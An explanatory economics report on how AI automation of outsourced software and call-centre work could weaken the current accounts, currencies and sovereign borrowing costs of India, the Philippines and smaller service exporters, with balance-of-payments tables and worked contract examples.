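# Sovereign debt and currency risk in countries dependent on exports AI can replace

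## How foreign earnings support a currency and a government's debt

India, the Philippines and several smaller economies earn much of their foreign currency by doing office work for companies abroad. This work includes writing and maintaining software, answering customers' calls, and processing payrolls and insurance claims, and AI systems can do a growing part of it. If foreign clients bought much less of it, these countries would have fewer dollars for fuel, food and foreign debts. Their currencies might then fall, and their governments might have to pay more to borrow. Economists know this sequence well from countries that export oil or copper, but it is unclear whether it will happen in countries that export office services. The Reserve Bank of India's *Developments in India’s Balance of Payments during the First Quarter* (2026) shows exports of computer services still growing in April–June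 2026.

### The balance of payments

A country's balance of payments summarizes the transactions between its residents and non-residents over a stated period. This definition comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency and writes the rules for these statistics. The accounts classify people by residence rather than nationality. A Filipino nurse who has settled in Dubai is a non-resident of the Philippines, so the money she sends home is recorded as a receipt from abroad.

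The current account has four parts, according to the Manila newspaper BusinessWorld (2026): goods, services, primary income (payments for labour and capital, such as interest and dividends) and secondary income (transfers, chiefly remittances from workers abroad). A country that pays out more on these items than it takes in runs a current account deficit. The capital and financial account mostly covers purchases of assets. A foreigner who builds a factory, buys a government bond or puts money in a local bank brings foreign currency into the country, and a resident who buys shares in New York sends it out.

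Whatever foreign currency is left over or missing after both accounts changes the country's foreign exchange reserves, the foreign-currency assets that its central bank can sell to meet payments or support its currency. As an equation:

current account + net capital and financial inflows = change in reserves

Statisticians add a term for errors and omissions because they never record every transaction. In a hypothetical country with a GDP of $500 billion, foreign investors become less willing to invest in the second year.

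| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods (exports minus imports) | −50 | −50 |
| Services (exports minus imports) | +25 | +25 |
| Primary income | −5 | −5 |
| Secondary income | +20 | +20 |
| **Current account** | **−10** | **−10** |
| Net capital and financial inflows | +13 | +4 |
| **Change in reserves** | **+3** | **−6** |

The current account deficit is 2 percent of GDP in both years. In the first, foreigners bring in more than enough to cover it, and the central bank adds $3 billion to its reserves. In the second, they bring in only $4 billion against a $10 billion deficit, so the central bank has to sell $6 billion of reserves. If it refuses and no new investors turn up, the deficit has to shrink to $4 billion, which means that residents import less or export more. This usually happens through a fall in the currency, which makes imports more expensive at home. Because the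 equation holds by construction, it implies that some item must change but not which one.

When the Manila press reports a "balance of payments deficit", it means the change in reserves, the bottom line of the table. Many newspaper readers mistake this for the current account deficit. In 2025 the Philippines had a balance of payments deficit of $5.7 billion and a current account deficit of $16.3 billion.

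### What pays for fuel and food

Exporters of oil and wheat mostly want to be paid in dollars. A refinery in Gujarat can seldom pay a supplier in the Gulf with rupees, because the supplier has little to spend them on. Drivers and power stations can't go long without fuel, so India has to keep finding the dollars. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Developments in India's Balance of Payments during the Fourth Quarter* (2026), India imported $173.9 billion of oil and petroleum products in the fiscal year from April 2025 to March 2026, more than a fifth of its goods imports. Its refiners sold $53.8 billion of petroleum products abroad, leaving a gap of $120.1 billion.

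The same release gives the full Indian accounts. The Daily Guardian's *Philippine BOP swings to deficit in 2025* (2026) reports comparable central bank data for the Philippines for calendar 2025. India's net inflow and the Philippine error term below are calculated as residuals from the other lines, and some totals are slightly off because of rounding.

| $ billion | India, April 2025–March 2026 | Philippines, 2025 |
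|---|---|---|
| Goods | −337.3 | −66.7 |
| Services | +216.6 | +13.2 |
| Primary income | −48.2 | +4.5 |
| Secondary income | +143.6 | +32.7 |
| **Current account** | **−25.2** | **−16.3** |
| Net capital and financial inflows | +1.8 | +11.0 |
| Errors and omissions | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| **Change in reserves** | **−23.6** | **−5.7** |

India's services surplus and its net transfers, most of them remittances, came to $360.2 billion, slightly more than its goods deficit. Interest, dividends and other income paid to foreigners then pushed the current account into a deficit of 0.6 percent of GDP. In the Philippines, services and transfers covered about 69 percent of the goods deficit, and most of that came from transfers. The small Philippine services surplus understates the country's earnings from services because it is net of $38.2 billion of service imports. Outsourcing firms alone earned an estimated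 $33.5 billion abroad. As a share of GDP, the Philippine current account deficit was also far larger than India's, at 3.3 percent.

The Indian column will probably change. IANS's *India's CAD dips to 2 per cent of GDP in July-September quarter* (2026) gives a newer figure of $22.6 billion for the current account deficit (CAD) in April–September 2025, nearly $6 billion more than the June release implies.

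Fuel prices can move these balances quickly. Allen, Caruso Bloeck and colleagues (2026), in the IMF's yearly review of countries' external positions, note that higher oil prices have historically coincided with weaker current accounts in energy-importing countries. India's petroleum import bill rose from $49.2 billion in April–June 2025 to $60.6 billion in April–June 2026. Ta-Asan (2026), in *Current account gap widens as imports outpace exports*, reported that the Philippine current account deficit widened by 51.7 percent in the first half of 2026, to $15.44 billion. Earlier in 2026, the central bank had expected a deficit of $15.3 billion for the whole year. Any loss of service income would therefore add to the strain that imports already put on these accounts.

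### What reserves can and cannot do

Reserves let a country keep paying for imports and foreign debt when its receipts fall short. Analysts commonly judge reserves by how many months of imports they would cover, with three months as an old rule of thumb, and by whether they exceed the foreign debt due within a year. The Philippines held $110.8 billion in reserves at the end of 2025. That was enough to cover 7.3 months of imports and other current payments, and it was 4.1 times the country's short-term foreign debt.

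Those reserves had grown from $106.3 billion a year earlier, even though the country's transactions with the rest of the world ran a $5.7 billion deficit. The central bank attributed the increase to the government's foreign-currency deposits, including proceeds from bonds sold abroad, to its own investment income, and to upward adjustments in gold and other reserve assets. Headline reserves can therefore rise in a year when the country pays out more than it earns and attracts from abroad.

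In 2026 India's foreign reserves followed capital flows more closely than the current account. In April–June the current account deficit was only $4.2 billion, but foreign investors pulled a net $9.6 billion out of Indian shares and bonds, and reserves fell by $8.1 billion. On 8 June, with the rupee close to 97 per dollar, the central bank opened a currency swap facility (The New Indian Express, *RBI forex swap inflows scale past USD 143.5 bn*, 2026). In such a swap, a bank exchanges dollars for rupees and agrees to reverse the exchange later. The central bank offered easy terms to banks and companies that raised dollars abroad, and most of the money came as foreign-currency deposits from Indians living overseas. In July–September non-resident deposits brought in $122.8 billion and reserves rose by $74.9 billion, although the current account deficit had widened to $19.2 billion. Syed (2026),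 in *India's CAD At $19.2 Bn In Sept Quarter On Primary Income Outflows*, called the rise in reserves a record and credited the swap facility.

Indian banks must repay those deposits with interest, whereas a software firm that collects a fee from a client in Ohio owes nothing afterwards. Borrowed dollars can cover a shortfall for a year or two, but if the lost income never comes back, borrowing to replace it adds to the country's debt every year.

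### Exchange rates and the terms of trade

Service exporters sell foreign currency to pay their local staff. An outsourcing firm in Manila earns dollars and sells them for pesos, for example, while an oil importer sells pesos for dollars. The nominal exchange rate is the price at which such trades take place. When dollars grow scarce, a government can let the currency fall, have the central bank sell reserves, or accept higher interest rates to attract foreign money. Allen and colleagues use an index that adds up all three, reasoning that a steady exchange rate may hide heavy sales of reserves. By that measure, the rupee came under pressure to depreciate in the second half of 2025, partly because of new American tariffs.

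The nominal rate alone does not tell a buyer in London whether Indian programmers have become cheaper, because wages and prices in India move too. The real exchange rate corrects for that:

real exchange rate = nominal rate × home price level ÷ foreign price level

Here the nominal rate is the amount of foreign currency that one unit of home currency buys, so a fall means depreciation. If the rupee loses 10 percent while Indian prices rise 10 percent more than prices abroad, the result is 0.90 × 1.10 = 0.99, and Indian work costs a foreigner almost what it did before. Statisticians usually calculate the rate against a basket of trading partners' currencies. Against such a basket, the peso fell 1.2 percent in nominal terms and 1.1 percent in real terms in 2025, so Philippine output became cheaper by nearly the full amount of the small depreciation. China's currency held broadly steady against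 the dollar in 2025 but fell in real terms, because prices in China rose more slowly than those abroad.

The terms of trade are a different ratio, the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. Suppose a country sells call-centre hours and buys oil. If the hourly fee falls by a tenth and the price of oil does not change, the terms of trade fall by a tenth, and the country must sell about 11 percent more hours to buy each barrel. But if clients stop buying hours while the going rate stays the same, the terms of trade do not change, however much income the country loses. For services that machines might replace, a price index could therefore miss most of the lost income.

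### What a government pays to borrow

A government collects taxes in its own currency. If it has borrowed in dollars, it must buy dollars to repay, and those ultimately come from exporters, remittances, foreign investors or the country's reserves. A government with healthy tax receipts can therefore still struggle to repay its dollar debt.

Lenders charge riskier governments higher interest. If the United States pays 4 percent on a ten-year Treasury bond and another government pays 6.5 percent on a ten-year dollar bond, that government's sovereign spread is 2.5 percentage points, or 250 basis points. The spread reflects both the chance of default and global market sentiment, so it can widen even when nothing has changed in the country itself. Yields on local-currency bonds are harder to compare with Treasury yields because they also reflect expected inflation and exchange rates.

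Who bears the loss from a depreciation depends on the currency of the debt. If the debt is in foreign currency, the government bears it, because each dollar it owes costs more in pesos or rupees. If the debt is in local currency, the foreign holder bears it, and may sell or ask for a higher yield next time. Poorer countries have historically been unable to borrow abroad in their own currency, a problem economists call "original sin." Allen and colleagues find that this problem has been fading, with domestic-currency liabilities now making up a larger share of what emerging economies owe to foreigners. That is the trend for emerging economies as a group, and some small service exporters may still owe mostly dollars.

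Credit rating agencies such as S&P, Moody's and Fitch condense all this into a grade for how likely a government is to pay its debts in full and on time. S&P and Fitch use a scale from AAA down to D, on which BBB− and above count as investment grade. Many pension funds and insurers restrict their holdings of lower-rated debt, so a one-notch downgrade from BBB− can shut out many of these buyers.

### How office work became an export

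Until the 1990s most office work had to be done near the people who used it. Cheap undersea cables and the internet removed that constraint, and American and British companies began to send programming, and then call handling and bookkeeping, to countries where graduates spoke English and earned a fraction of the pay. The rush to repair computer systems before the year 2000 brought Indian software firms many of their early clients, while the Philippines became strongest in voice calls. The work now reaches foreign customers in three ways. An independent contractor, such as Infosys of Bengaluru, is a local company that sells to many clients. A foreign-owned outsourcer, such as the American company Concentrix in the Philippines, does the same kind of work through a local subsidiary. A global capability centre is an office that a multinational owns in a lower-cost country to do its own technical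 or support work, as JPMorgan Chase does in India, so another part of the same company pays for the export. In all three cases the fee counts as a service export in the current account, but profits that belong to a foreign parent also count as primary income paid abroad.

### From lost sales to dearer debt

Governments face the risk that a fall in service exports will weaken the current account, which would lower the exchange rate and in turn raise the cost of government borrowing. Each step may have only a weak effect on the next, or none.

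When a call centre loses a contract, it also stops paying for foreign software licences and sends less profit to its foreign parent, so the country loses less foreign exchange than the call centre loses in revenue. A wider current account deficit need not weaken the currency while foreigners are willing to finance it, and for a time the central bank can attract the money, as India's did in 2026. A weaker currency costs a government much less if it owes rupees rather than dollars. It also makes the country's remaining exports cheaper, which helps as long as foreigners still want to buy them.

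The steps may also come in another order. Investors who expect service exports to collapse can sell a country's bonds and currency years before its call centres lose any clients. The government's borrowing costs would then rise while the trade figures still looked healthy.

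## How much foreign income depends on services AI can do

India exported $421.3 billion of services in the fiscal year ending March 2026, according to government figures in IANS's *FTAs, trade promotion events help India's services exports rise to $421.3 billion* (2026). This included $206.6 billion of telecommunications, computer and information services and $124.2 billion of business services. These categories are too broad to show how much of the income AI could threaten, since business services include architects as well as bookkeepers. The Reserve Bank of India's annual survey of companies that export software and office work gives a better indication.

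### India's software exports

The Reserve Bank of India estimated India's software services exports at $221.4 billion in 2025–26, a little over half of all service exports (Business Standard, *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26*, 2026). Only 2,363 of the 7,569 companies it contacted responded, but these included most of the large ones and accounted for about 89 percent of the total. The bank estimates the rest. It also uses the survey results to compile India's external accounts (Reserve Bank of India, *RBI launches Survey on Computer Software and Information Technology Enabled Services*, 2026).

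| Activity, 2025–26 | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IT services | 147.0 | 66.4% |
| Software product development | 6.4 | 2.9% |
| BPO services | 56.0 | 25.3% |
| Engineering services | 12.0 | 5.4% |
| **Total** | **221.4** | **100%** |

IT services means building, running and maintaining clients' computer systems. Engineering services include product design and factory automation, and much of that work is probably harder for AI to take over.

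The BPO line is hard to interpret. Reserve Bank of India's *Survey on Computer Software and Information Technology Enabled Services Exports* (2025) puts $42.3 billion of the previous year's $55.8 billion in BPO exports, about three-quarters, under "other BPO services", and has no separate line for call centres. Accounting, bookkeeping and tax work earned $8.2 billion and business consulting $3.8 billion. Medical transcription and document management shrank from $0.8 billion to $0.1 billion in a year. Automation may explain the drop, since software can now turn speech into text cheaply, but so could one large exporter reporting its sales under another heading.

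American customers bought $119.7 billion of the 2025–26 total, or 54.1 percent, and British customers bought another $34 billion. Europe as a whole took 31.8 percent and Asia only 6.3 percent. A change in how American companies buy office work would therefore affect more than half of these exports at once. Exporters invoiced 72.6 percent of their sales in dollars, well above the American share, so some customers elsewhere also pay in dollars. They invoiced only 6.3 percent in rupees, so losing almost any contract means losing foreign currency.

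Staff working away from the client's premises, mostly in India, delivered $203.0 billion of the exports. The other $18.4 billion came from staff sent to work at the client's site, who spend part of their pay abroad.

Some headlines quote a larger figure, as in IANS's *India's IT software exports rise 9.5 pc to cross $239 bn* (2026). That figure includes $17.9 billion that foreign subsidiaries of Indian companies sold to local customers. For the balance of payments, $221.4 billion is the right figure because it excludes these sales. When the Texas subsidiary of an Indian company serves a Texas hospital, both are American residents, so India's accounts record only the subsidiary's profit.

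These exports are worth slightly more than India's services surplus of $216.6 billion. Without them, and with the same service imports, India would run a deficit in services as well as goods. Sales to American customers alone nearly equaled India's petroleum trade deficit.

### Why Nasscom reports more

Nasscom, the association of India's technology companies, estimated exports of $246 billion for the same year, $24.6 billion more than the Reserve Bank's figure, Business Standard reported. Newspapers more often quote the $315 billion in Nasscom (2026), which is the industry's revenue and includes sales to customers in India. The $315 billion also covers hardware, as well as IT services, outsourcing, software products and engineering research, according to Dataquest's *Nasscom outlook*.

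The difference between the two export figures is harder to explain. Adding the foreign subsidiaries' sales to the Reserve Bank's figure brings it to $239.3 billion and closes most of the gap, so Nasscom may be counting the worldwide revenue of Indian companies, much as their annual accounts do. Timing also matters, because Nasscom published its estimate on 24 February 2026, five weeks before the fiscal year ended, while the Reserve Bank began its survey in June.

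Nasscom also revises its totals substantially after publication. It raised its estimate of 2024–25 revenue from $282.6 billion to $297 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Indian Tech Industry Revenues to Grow 6.1% to $315 Bn in FY26* (2026). The $14.4 billion increase is more than India earns from engineering service exports in a year. Nasscom remains the usual source for job figures. It expected the industry to employ 5.95 million people in 2025–26, including those who serve Indian customers.

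### The Philippines

The Philippine outsourcing industry expected to earn $40 billion in export revenue in 2025, according to Daily Tribune's *IT-BPM sector adds 80K jobs, on track in $40-B revenues* (2026). The industry employed 1.9 million people, and Manila Bulletin (2026) counted around 160 global capability centres among its employers. The central bank's estimate is lower, at $33.5 billion, probably because the industry association defines the sector more broadly.

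Every ratio depends on whether it uses the industry's figure for outsourcing or the central bank's. The current account deficit and its ratio to GDP imply a GDP of about $494 billion. On that basis, outsourcing was about 8 percent of GDP using the industry's figure and about 7 percent using the central bank's.

Published ratios sometimes mix the two. AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, puts the industry's 2024 revenue at $38 billion, or 8.2 percent of GDP, and its share of service exports at about 64 percent. But $38 billion would have been 75 percent of that year's service exports. The 64 percent share fits the central bank's estimate of $32.0 billion much better. In 2025 the central bank's figure came to 65 percent of service exports.

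Only remittances bring in more foreign currency. Filipinos abroad sent $35.6 billion home through banks in 2025, which Daily Tribune (2026) puts at 7.3 percent of GDP. Electronics, the largest category of goods exports, earned $25.2 billion, some of which paid for imported components.

The Daily Guardian reported that the Philippines earned $63.4 billion from goods exports, $51.5 billion from service exports and $17.7 billion in primary income. Net transfers added $32.7 billion, bringing current account receipts to about $165 billion. Outsourcing supplied about a fifth of that, or nearly a quarter using the industry's figure. These shares are slightly too high because the total counts transfers after subtracting what the country sends abroad.

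The industry that earns this money accounted for only 3.8 percent of employment in 2024, according to AMRO. Contact centres, which handle sales, customer service and technical support, accounted for 89 percent of the industry's jobs and 83 percent of its revenue. By those shares, annual revenue was about $19,700 per contact-centre job and about $32,600 per job elsewhere in the industry.

### Comparing the two countries, and smaller ones

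The table below uses the central banks' figures for exposed service exports. India's ratio to GDP is approximate because its GDP is inferred from its current account deficit. A deficit of 0.6 percent of GDP implies a GDP of about $4.2 trillion, but because the 0.6 is rounded, GDP could be anywhere from $3.9 trillion to $4.6 trillion.

| | India, 2025–26 | Philippines, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed service exports | $221.4 billion | $33.5 billion |
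| Share of GDP | about 5% | about 7% |
| Share of all service exports | 53% | 65% |
| Compared with the goods deficit | 66% | 50% |
| Compared with net transfers, mostly remittances | 154% | 103% |
| Largest activity | IT services, 66% of these exports | Contact centres, 83% of industry revenue (2024) |
| Main customer | United States, 54% | North America, 70% (2023) |
| Jobs | 5.95 million in the whole technology industry | 1.9 million in outsourcing |

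India relies more than the Philippines on exports of services AI can do to pay for its goods deficit, but its industry spans several kinds of work. The Philippines depends on these exports more in proportion to its economy and earns most of that income from customer service. AI that handled calls well would therefore threaten a large part of Philippine outsourcing but a much smaller part of India's exports, and the reverse is true of AI that wrote and maintained software well. The Philippines' reserves equal about 40 months of its outsourcing exports.

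Jamaica, Costa Rica, Sri Lanka and Pakistan sell similar services on a smaller scale, but these exports can matter as much to a small economy as India's do to India. Exports of $1 billion would be negligible for India, but in a $20 billion economy, roughly the size of Jamaica's, they would equal 5 percent of GDP, which is about India's ratio. Small exporters also have different sources of other foreign income, such as tourism in Jamaica and medical devices in Costa Rica, so it helps to compare service exports with all current account receipts as well as with GDP. The most worrying case would be a country with a high share on both measures, few reserves and a single foreign customer.

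### Outsourced work and replaceable work

These totals measure work that companies send abroad, not all of which AI can do. An engineer who visits a client's factory to fix a production line earns export income, but a chatbot is unlikely to replace that work. Software could take over the work of a clerk who types up records in a Manila city hall, but that job brings in no foreign currency. Counting all software and BPO exports as exposed therefore gives a rough upper limit on what these industries could lose.

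To estimate how much of this income depends on work AI can do, economists use task-exposure studies, which compare what a job requires with what AI can do. In the IMF working paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, Cucio and Hennig (2025) applied two exposure scores to Philippine workers. Other economists had built both scores from O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations in detail.

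Felten and colleagues built the first score, for exposure, in 2021. They listed ten applications of AI, among them reading comprehension, translation, speech recognition and strategy games. Using a large set of survey responses, they rated how relevant each application was to each human ability that jobs require. Adding up an ability's ten ratings gave its AI rating. O*NET supplied the weight of each ability in an occupation, based on how much the job uses it and how important it is there. An occupation's score is the weighted average:

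exposure = sum of (AI rating of ability × weight of ability in the job) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose that understanding speech has an AI rating of 6 and manual dexterity a rating of 1. The weights for a call-centre clerk's job are 4 for speech and 1 for dexterity, so the job scores (6 × 4 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5 = 5. The weights for a janitor's job are 1 and 4, so it scores (6 × 1 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2. Felten and colleagues did this for 774 occupations and rescaled the results so the median was zero.

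A high exposure score does not show whether AI would help or replace a worker, so Pizzinelli and colleagues added a score for complementarity in 2023. It combines six features of a job: communication, responsibility, physical conditions, how critical its decisions are, how routine it is and the skills it needs. Lawyers score high on both, because AI can do a lot of legal reading but clients and courts still want a person to be responsible for it. Clerks score high on exposure but low on complementarity.

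Cucio and Hennig matched both scores to the Philippine labour force survey of October 2022. They called a score high if it was above the median.

| Exposure | Complementarity | Share of workers | Typical jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 22% | Managers, teachers, lawyers, civil engineers |
| High | Low | 14% | Customer service staff, accountants, secretaries |
| Low | Not applicable | 64% | Farm workers, builders, cleaners, waiters |

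They regard the 14 percent as at risk of displacement and the 22 percent as more likely to gain productivity. Office support and call centres had the highest share of at-risk jobs among the service activities they examined. Contact-centre information clerks made up 73 percent of workers in that activity.

BPO staff are only about 3 percent of the Philippine workforce, so more than three-quarters of the workers at risk have other employers. The government employs many of them as general and bookkeeping clerks. Replacing a government clerk would cost a household its income but would barely affect the balance of payments. The percentage of workers at risk is therefore a poor measure of the external risk, which is mostly in the BPO industry because it earns about a fifth of the country's foreign income with few employees.

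### Why exposure is not a forecast

These categories are relative because the cut-off is the median. Half of the scored occupations will fall above it whether AI is good at everything or at almost nothing. "Highly exposed" means more exposed than the typical occupation, not that AI can do the job or do it at a particular cost.

The scores also assume that a job involves the same tasks in the Philippines as in the United States. Cucio and Hennig cite research suggesting that some occupations in developing countries are more routine, and conclude that their estimates are conservative. The scores may also understate what AI can now do because the list of AI applications dates from 2021, before ChatGPT.

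Other features of the analysis have the opposite effect. It is a snapshot, so it leaves out retraining, new kinds of work and workers moving between industries. It also doesn't account for whether clients will buy more of a service once it becomes cheaper. AI can also help call-centre workers, even though their work has low complementarity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose 2023 study Cucio and Hennig cite, found that generative AI raised the productivity of novice contact-centre workers most and did little for experienced ones.

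Earlier estimates are a reason for caution about how much of this work AI can do. In 2017 the International Labour Organization judged that 89 percent of Philippine business process outsourcing workers were at high risk of automation, mainly from cloud computing and software that carries out fixed routines. Yet the industry grew from 1.7 million workers in 2023 to 1.9 million in 2025. Ng and colleagues estimated in 2023 that only one percent of all Philippine workers would use generative AI for more than a fifth of their work. Even if all of those workers were in outsourcing, they would make up less than a third of the industry. The two estimates can't both be a good guide to what call centres face, and the 2017 one was about older technology. Neither shows how much work today's AI will take.

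Jobs and export income may also move in different directions. In July 2026 the industry association, IBPAP (2026), projected revenue of $43.3–50.5 billion and 1.85–2.14 million jobs by 2028. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reported its earlier targets as $59 billion and 2.5 million jobs. At the bottom of the new range, the industry would earn more than in 2025 with fewer workers. A country can therefore lose exposed jobs without losing foreign currency, as long as local firms still collect the fees. It could also lose the fees with little earlier change in employment if clients took the work back and ran the AI themselves.

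### How this compares with commodity dependence

UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, calls an economy commodity-dependent when commodities, mainly energy, mining and farm products, make up more than 60 percent of its merchandise exports. *The State of Commodity Dependence 2025* (2025) counted 95 such economies among 143 developing ones in 2021–2023, including more than 80 percent of the least developed countries. Reliance on one kind of export can last a long time. UNCTAD's count across all 195 member states fell only from 106 to 103 in about a decade, and 99 countries were in the group at both dates.

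The 60 percent threshold comes from an UNCTAD analysis of living standards, which used quantile regression to estimate how human development varies with several factors, including the share of commodities in exports. Quantile regression estimates a relationship at different points of a distribution instead of only at the average. UNCTAD did not design the threshold to predict currency crises, and it cannot simply be applied to call centre exports.

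The measure also leaves out services. A hypothetical country that exports $6 billion of copper, $1 billion of clothing and $7 billion of call-centre work would have a commodity share of 86 percent under UNCTAD's formula, which divides copper by goods exports alone. Copper would be only 43 percent of its total exports, and call-centre work would be half.

The Philippines is below UNCTAD's threshold for commodity dependence. Electronics, machinery and other manufactures made up 57 percent of its goods exports in 2025, which leaves at most 43 percent for commodities. Outsourcing made up 29 percent of its combined exports of goods and services, using the central bank's figure. That is about half of UNCTAD's threshold, although the threshold was set for goods. The share is still large, since most of it comes from one activity and from customers in one region. Oil buyers can also return when the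 price falls far enough, but a bank that has replaced its call centre with software may have no reason to hire the call centre again, even at the lowest wages its staff could live on.

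## How AI changes the price, volume and ownership of outsourced services

An Ohio bank that starts using AI can keep its call centre in Manila and pay less for each call. It can also buy more calls because they are cheaper, or run the software itself and buy none. Each case changes Philippine export income differently, so it helps to split that income into its parts.

### Price, units and share

The foreign currency a country earns from a service is the price of one unit of work times the number of units sold. A unit is something the client wants, such as a repaired program or a resolved complaint. Many contracts bill by the hour, and the price of a unit then has two parts:

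revenue = price per unit × units sold

price per unit = hourly rate × hours per unit

AI first reduces the hours a job takes. If an AI agent cuts a programmer's repair job from ten hours to six, a client who pays by the hour pays 40 percent less at the same rate. Under a fixed-price contract, the exporter keeps the saving until the client asks for a lower price, usually at renewal.

Cheaper work may attract more orders. The price elasticity of demand, written ε, is the percentage by which units sold rise when the price falls by 1 percent. For small changes, the percentage change in revenue is roughly the change in price plus the change in units, and the change in units is −ε times the change in price:

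% change in revenue ≈ % change in price × (1 − ε)

Because the price falls, revenue rises only if 1 − ε is negative, that is, if ε exceeds one. For large price changes, if the elasticity stays constant, the ratio of new to old revenue is (new price ÷ old price) raised to the power 1 − ε.

| Fall in unit price | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −11% | 0% | +12% |
| 40% | −23% | 0% | +29% |
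| 60% | −37% | 0% | +58% |

Past export data are a poor guide to this elasticity. Gajbhiye, Kundu and colleagues (2024), in *What Drives India's Services Exports?*, found that both global demand and relative prices affect India's service exports. But when India alone becomes cheaper, it takes clients from Poland or Mexico. AI cuts costs for Polish and Mexican firms too, so an Indian exporter gains only if clients buy more of the service in total. The fee is also only part of a client's spending on a project. If it is half, a 40 percent cut in the fee lowers the project's cost by only 20 percent, and the client's demand responds to that smaller figure.

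Clients may also take some of the work elsewhere. If the price falls by 40 percent and a fifth of the units leave the country, export revenue rises only when the elasticity of demand exceeds 1.44. A multinational that cancels a contract with Infosys and gives the work to its own office in Bengaluru still pays for an Indian export, but India loses the income if the work goes to the multinational's head office abroad or to an American software company. Deploying and supervising AI for clients is new work that adds units and may command a higher price.

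### A software contract

Coding agents can write code, generate tests, look for bugs and move old systems to new platforms, the jobs on which Indian contractors have traditionally trained their junior programmers. Wipro, one of the largest contractors, disclosed in September 2026 that its internal use of AI had freed up capacity equal to 20,000 employees, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (2026). That is less than a tenth of its workforce of well over 200,000, and the company retrained and redeployed the staff.

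In a hypothetical example, an American insurer orders 100 changes to its claims system each year from a contractor in Pune. Each change takes 200 hours and costs the insurer $6,000, at $30 an hour. AI agents cut the hours to 120, which saves $2,400, but the contractor spends $400 per change on AI. The insurer bargains for $1,500 of the $2,000 net saving, so the price drops by a quarter to $4,500.

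| | Before | After, weak demand | After, strong demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes ordered per year | 100 | 115 | 150 |
| Price per change | $6,000 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Export revenue | $600,000 | $517,500 | $675,000 |
| Programmer hours | 20,000 | 13,800 | 18,000 |

The contractor needs 134 orders to earn as much as before. An insurer with a long backlog of postponed improvements might well order 150. Revenue would then rise by 12.5 percent, and the work would take 10 percent fewer programmer hours. An insurer whose own managers and testers can handle only a few more changes might stop at 115, and revenue would fall. The same technology and price cut can therefore raise or lower India's export income, but the contractor needs fewer programmers per dollar of revenue either way.

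### A call centre

Demand for customer support has less room to grow, because people seldom phone their bank more often when answering calls costs the bank less. Companies could still add phone support where they now offer none.

AI can assist customer service workers or handle customer contacts alone. In a 2025 study, workers with AI assistance resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Intercom, an American software company, has charged 99 cents for each customer conversation that its AI agent resolves without a worker.

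Suppose an American phone company buys a million calls a year from Manila. An agent costs $12 an hour and handles four calls, so a call costs $3 and the contract is worth $3 million. If AI helps agents handle 15 percent more calls an hour and the client captures the whole gain, the contract falls to $2.61 million. Suppose the phone company also sends the easiest 40 percent of calls to an AI agent at $1 each. If the 600,000 calls left for Manila take 25 percent longer, agents with AI assistance handle 3.68 an hour, each call costs $3.26, and Manila earns $1.96 million, 35 percent less than before AI.

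The Manila contractor's revenue would return to $3 million only if the phone company's total calls rose by 53 percent. The company's average cost per call has fallen by only 21 percent, to $2.36, so the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 1.8, which is implausibly high for phone support. The contractor does better if it runs the AI itself and bills the client for all the calls. Its revenue is then $2.36 million, out of which it must pay the software maker.

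### India since 2023

Indian software service exports grew by 7.3 percent in 2024–25 and by 8.2 percent in 2025–26. According to Huxiu's account of the Reserve Bank's September 2026 survey, IT services rose 12 percent, from $131.3 billion to $147 billion, and accounted for 94 percent of the total increase. Engineering services grew by 11 percent, business process outsourcing (BPO) exports barely changed, and software products declined slightly.

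The Reserve Bank of India's previous survey shows that BPO exports grew by 11 percent in 2024–25, from $50.1 billion. In 2025–26 they grew by 0.4 percent. This slowdown is consistent with the call-centre example, but one flat year is weak evidence, because a large exporter may have reported its sales under another heading.

India's largest IT companies grew more slowly than its software exports. Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) compared the ten largest listed IT firms with the balance-of-payments measure of software exports, which differs from the survey's. Exports rose 12.8 percent in 2025–26, to $203.7 billion, while the ten firms' combined revenue rose 3.6 percent, to $93.3 billion. Even if all the added revenue came from exports, it accounted for only 14 percent of export growth. The firms' revenue equaled 71.9 percent of software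 exports in 2017–18 and 45.8 percent in 2025–26, the lowest in 20 years.

Business Standard suggests that multinationals' global capability centres took the work. Huxiu reports about 2,117 centres, with 2.36 million staff and $100 billion in revenue. The Reserve Bank of India's figures for 2024–25 fit this explanation. Exports by private limited companies, the usual legal form for a multinational's Indian subsidiary, grew 11.6 percent, while exports by public limited companies, which include the listed contractors, grew 1.3 percent.

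Ownership also affects how quickly AI savings reach the client. A capability centre usually bills its parent for its costs plus a small markup, so the parent has no fixed price to renegotiate. If AI lets a centre in Hyderabad do its work with 800 people instead of 1,000, its export revenue falls by about a fifth as soon as the staff leave, unless the parent sends it more work. A contractor with a fixed-price contract could keep some of that saving for a year or two. India's growth now depends more on capability centres, which cannot delay the fall in revenue this way.

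Contractors' financial cushion is also shrinking as clients ask for lower prices and shorter contracts, and some have used AI to take work back. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, now ties payment to results in about 80 percent of its contracts for business services such as finance and human resources, roughly double the share before generative AI spread. The company doesn't lose money on these contracts when its hours fall, but shorter contracts let clients renegotiate the price sooner. The head of HFS Research, which studies the outsourcing industry, said in Outlook Business' *Economic Survey Flags Risks to India's IT Cost Advantage* that selling services priced like software products would take sales from the contractors' existing business.

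The big contractors have nearly stopped adding staff. TCS announced about 12,200 job cuts in 2025, and the leading IT firms together added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of 2025–26, according to ING figures cited by Huxiu. Their revenue grew by only 1 to 3 percent in April–June 2026, while revenue at two smaller firms, Persistent and Coforge, grew by 16 percent and about a third, respectively. TCS and Infosys plan teams of up to about 8,900 and 6,000 engineers, respectively, to work inside clients' businesses and fit AI to them. This work would be a new source of revenue, but neither plan shows what clients will pay for it.

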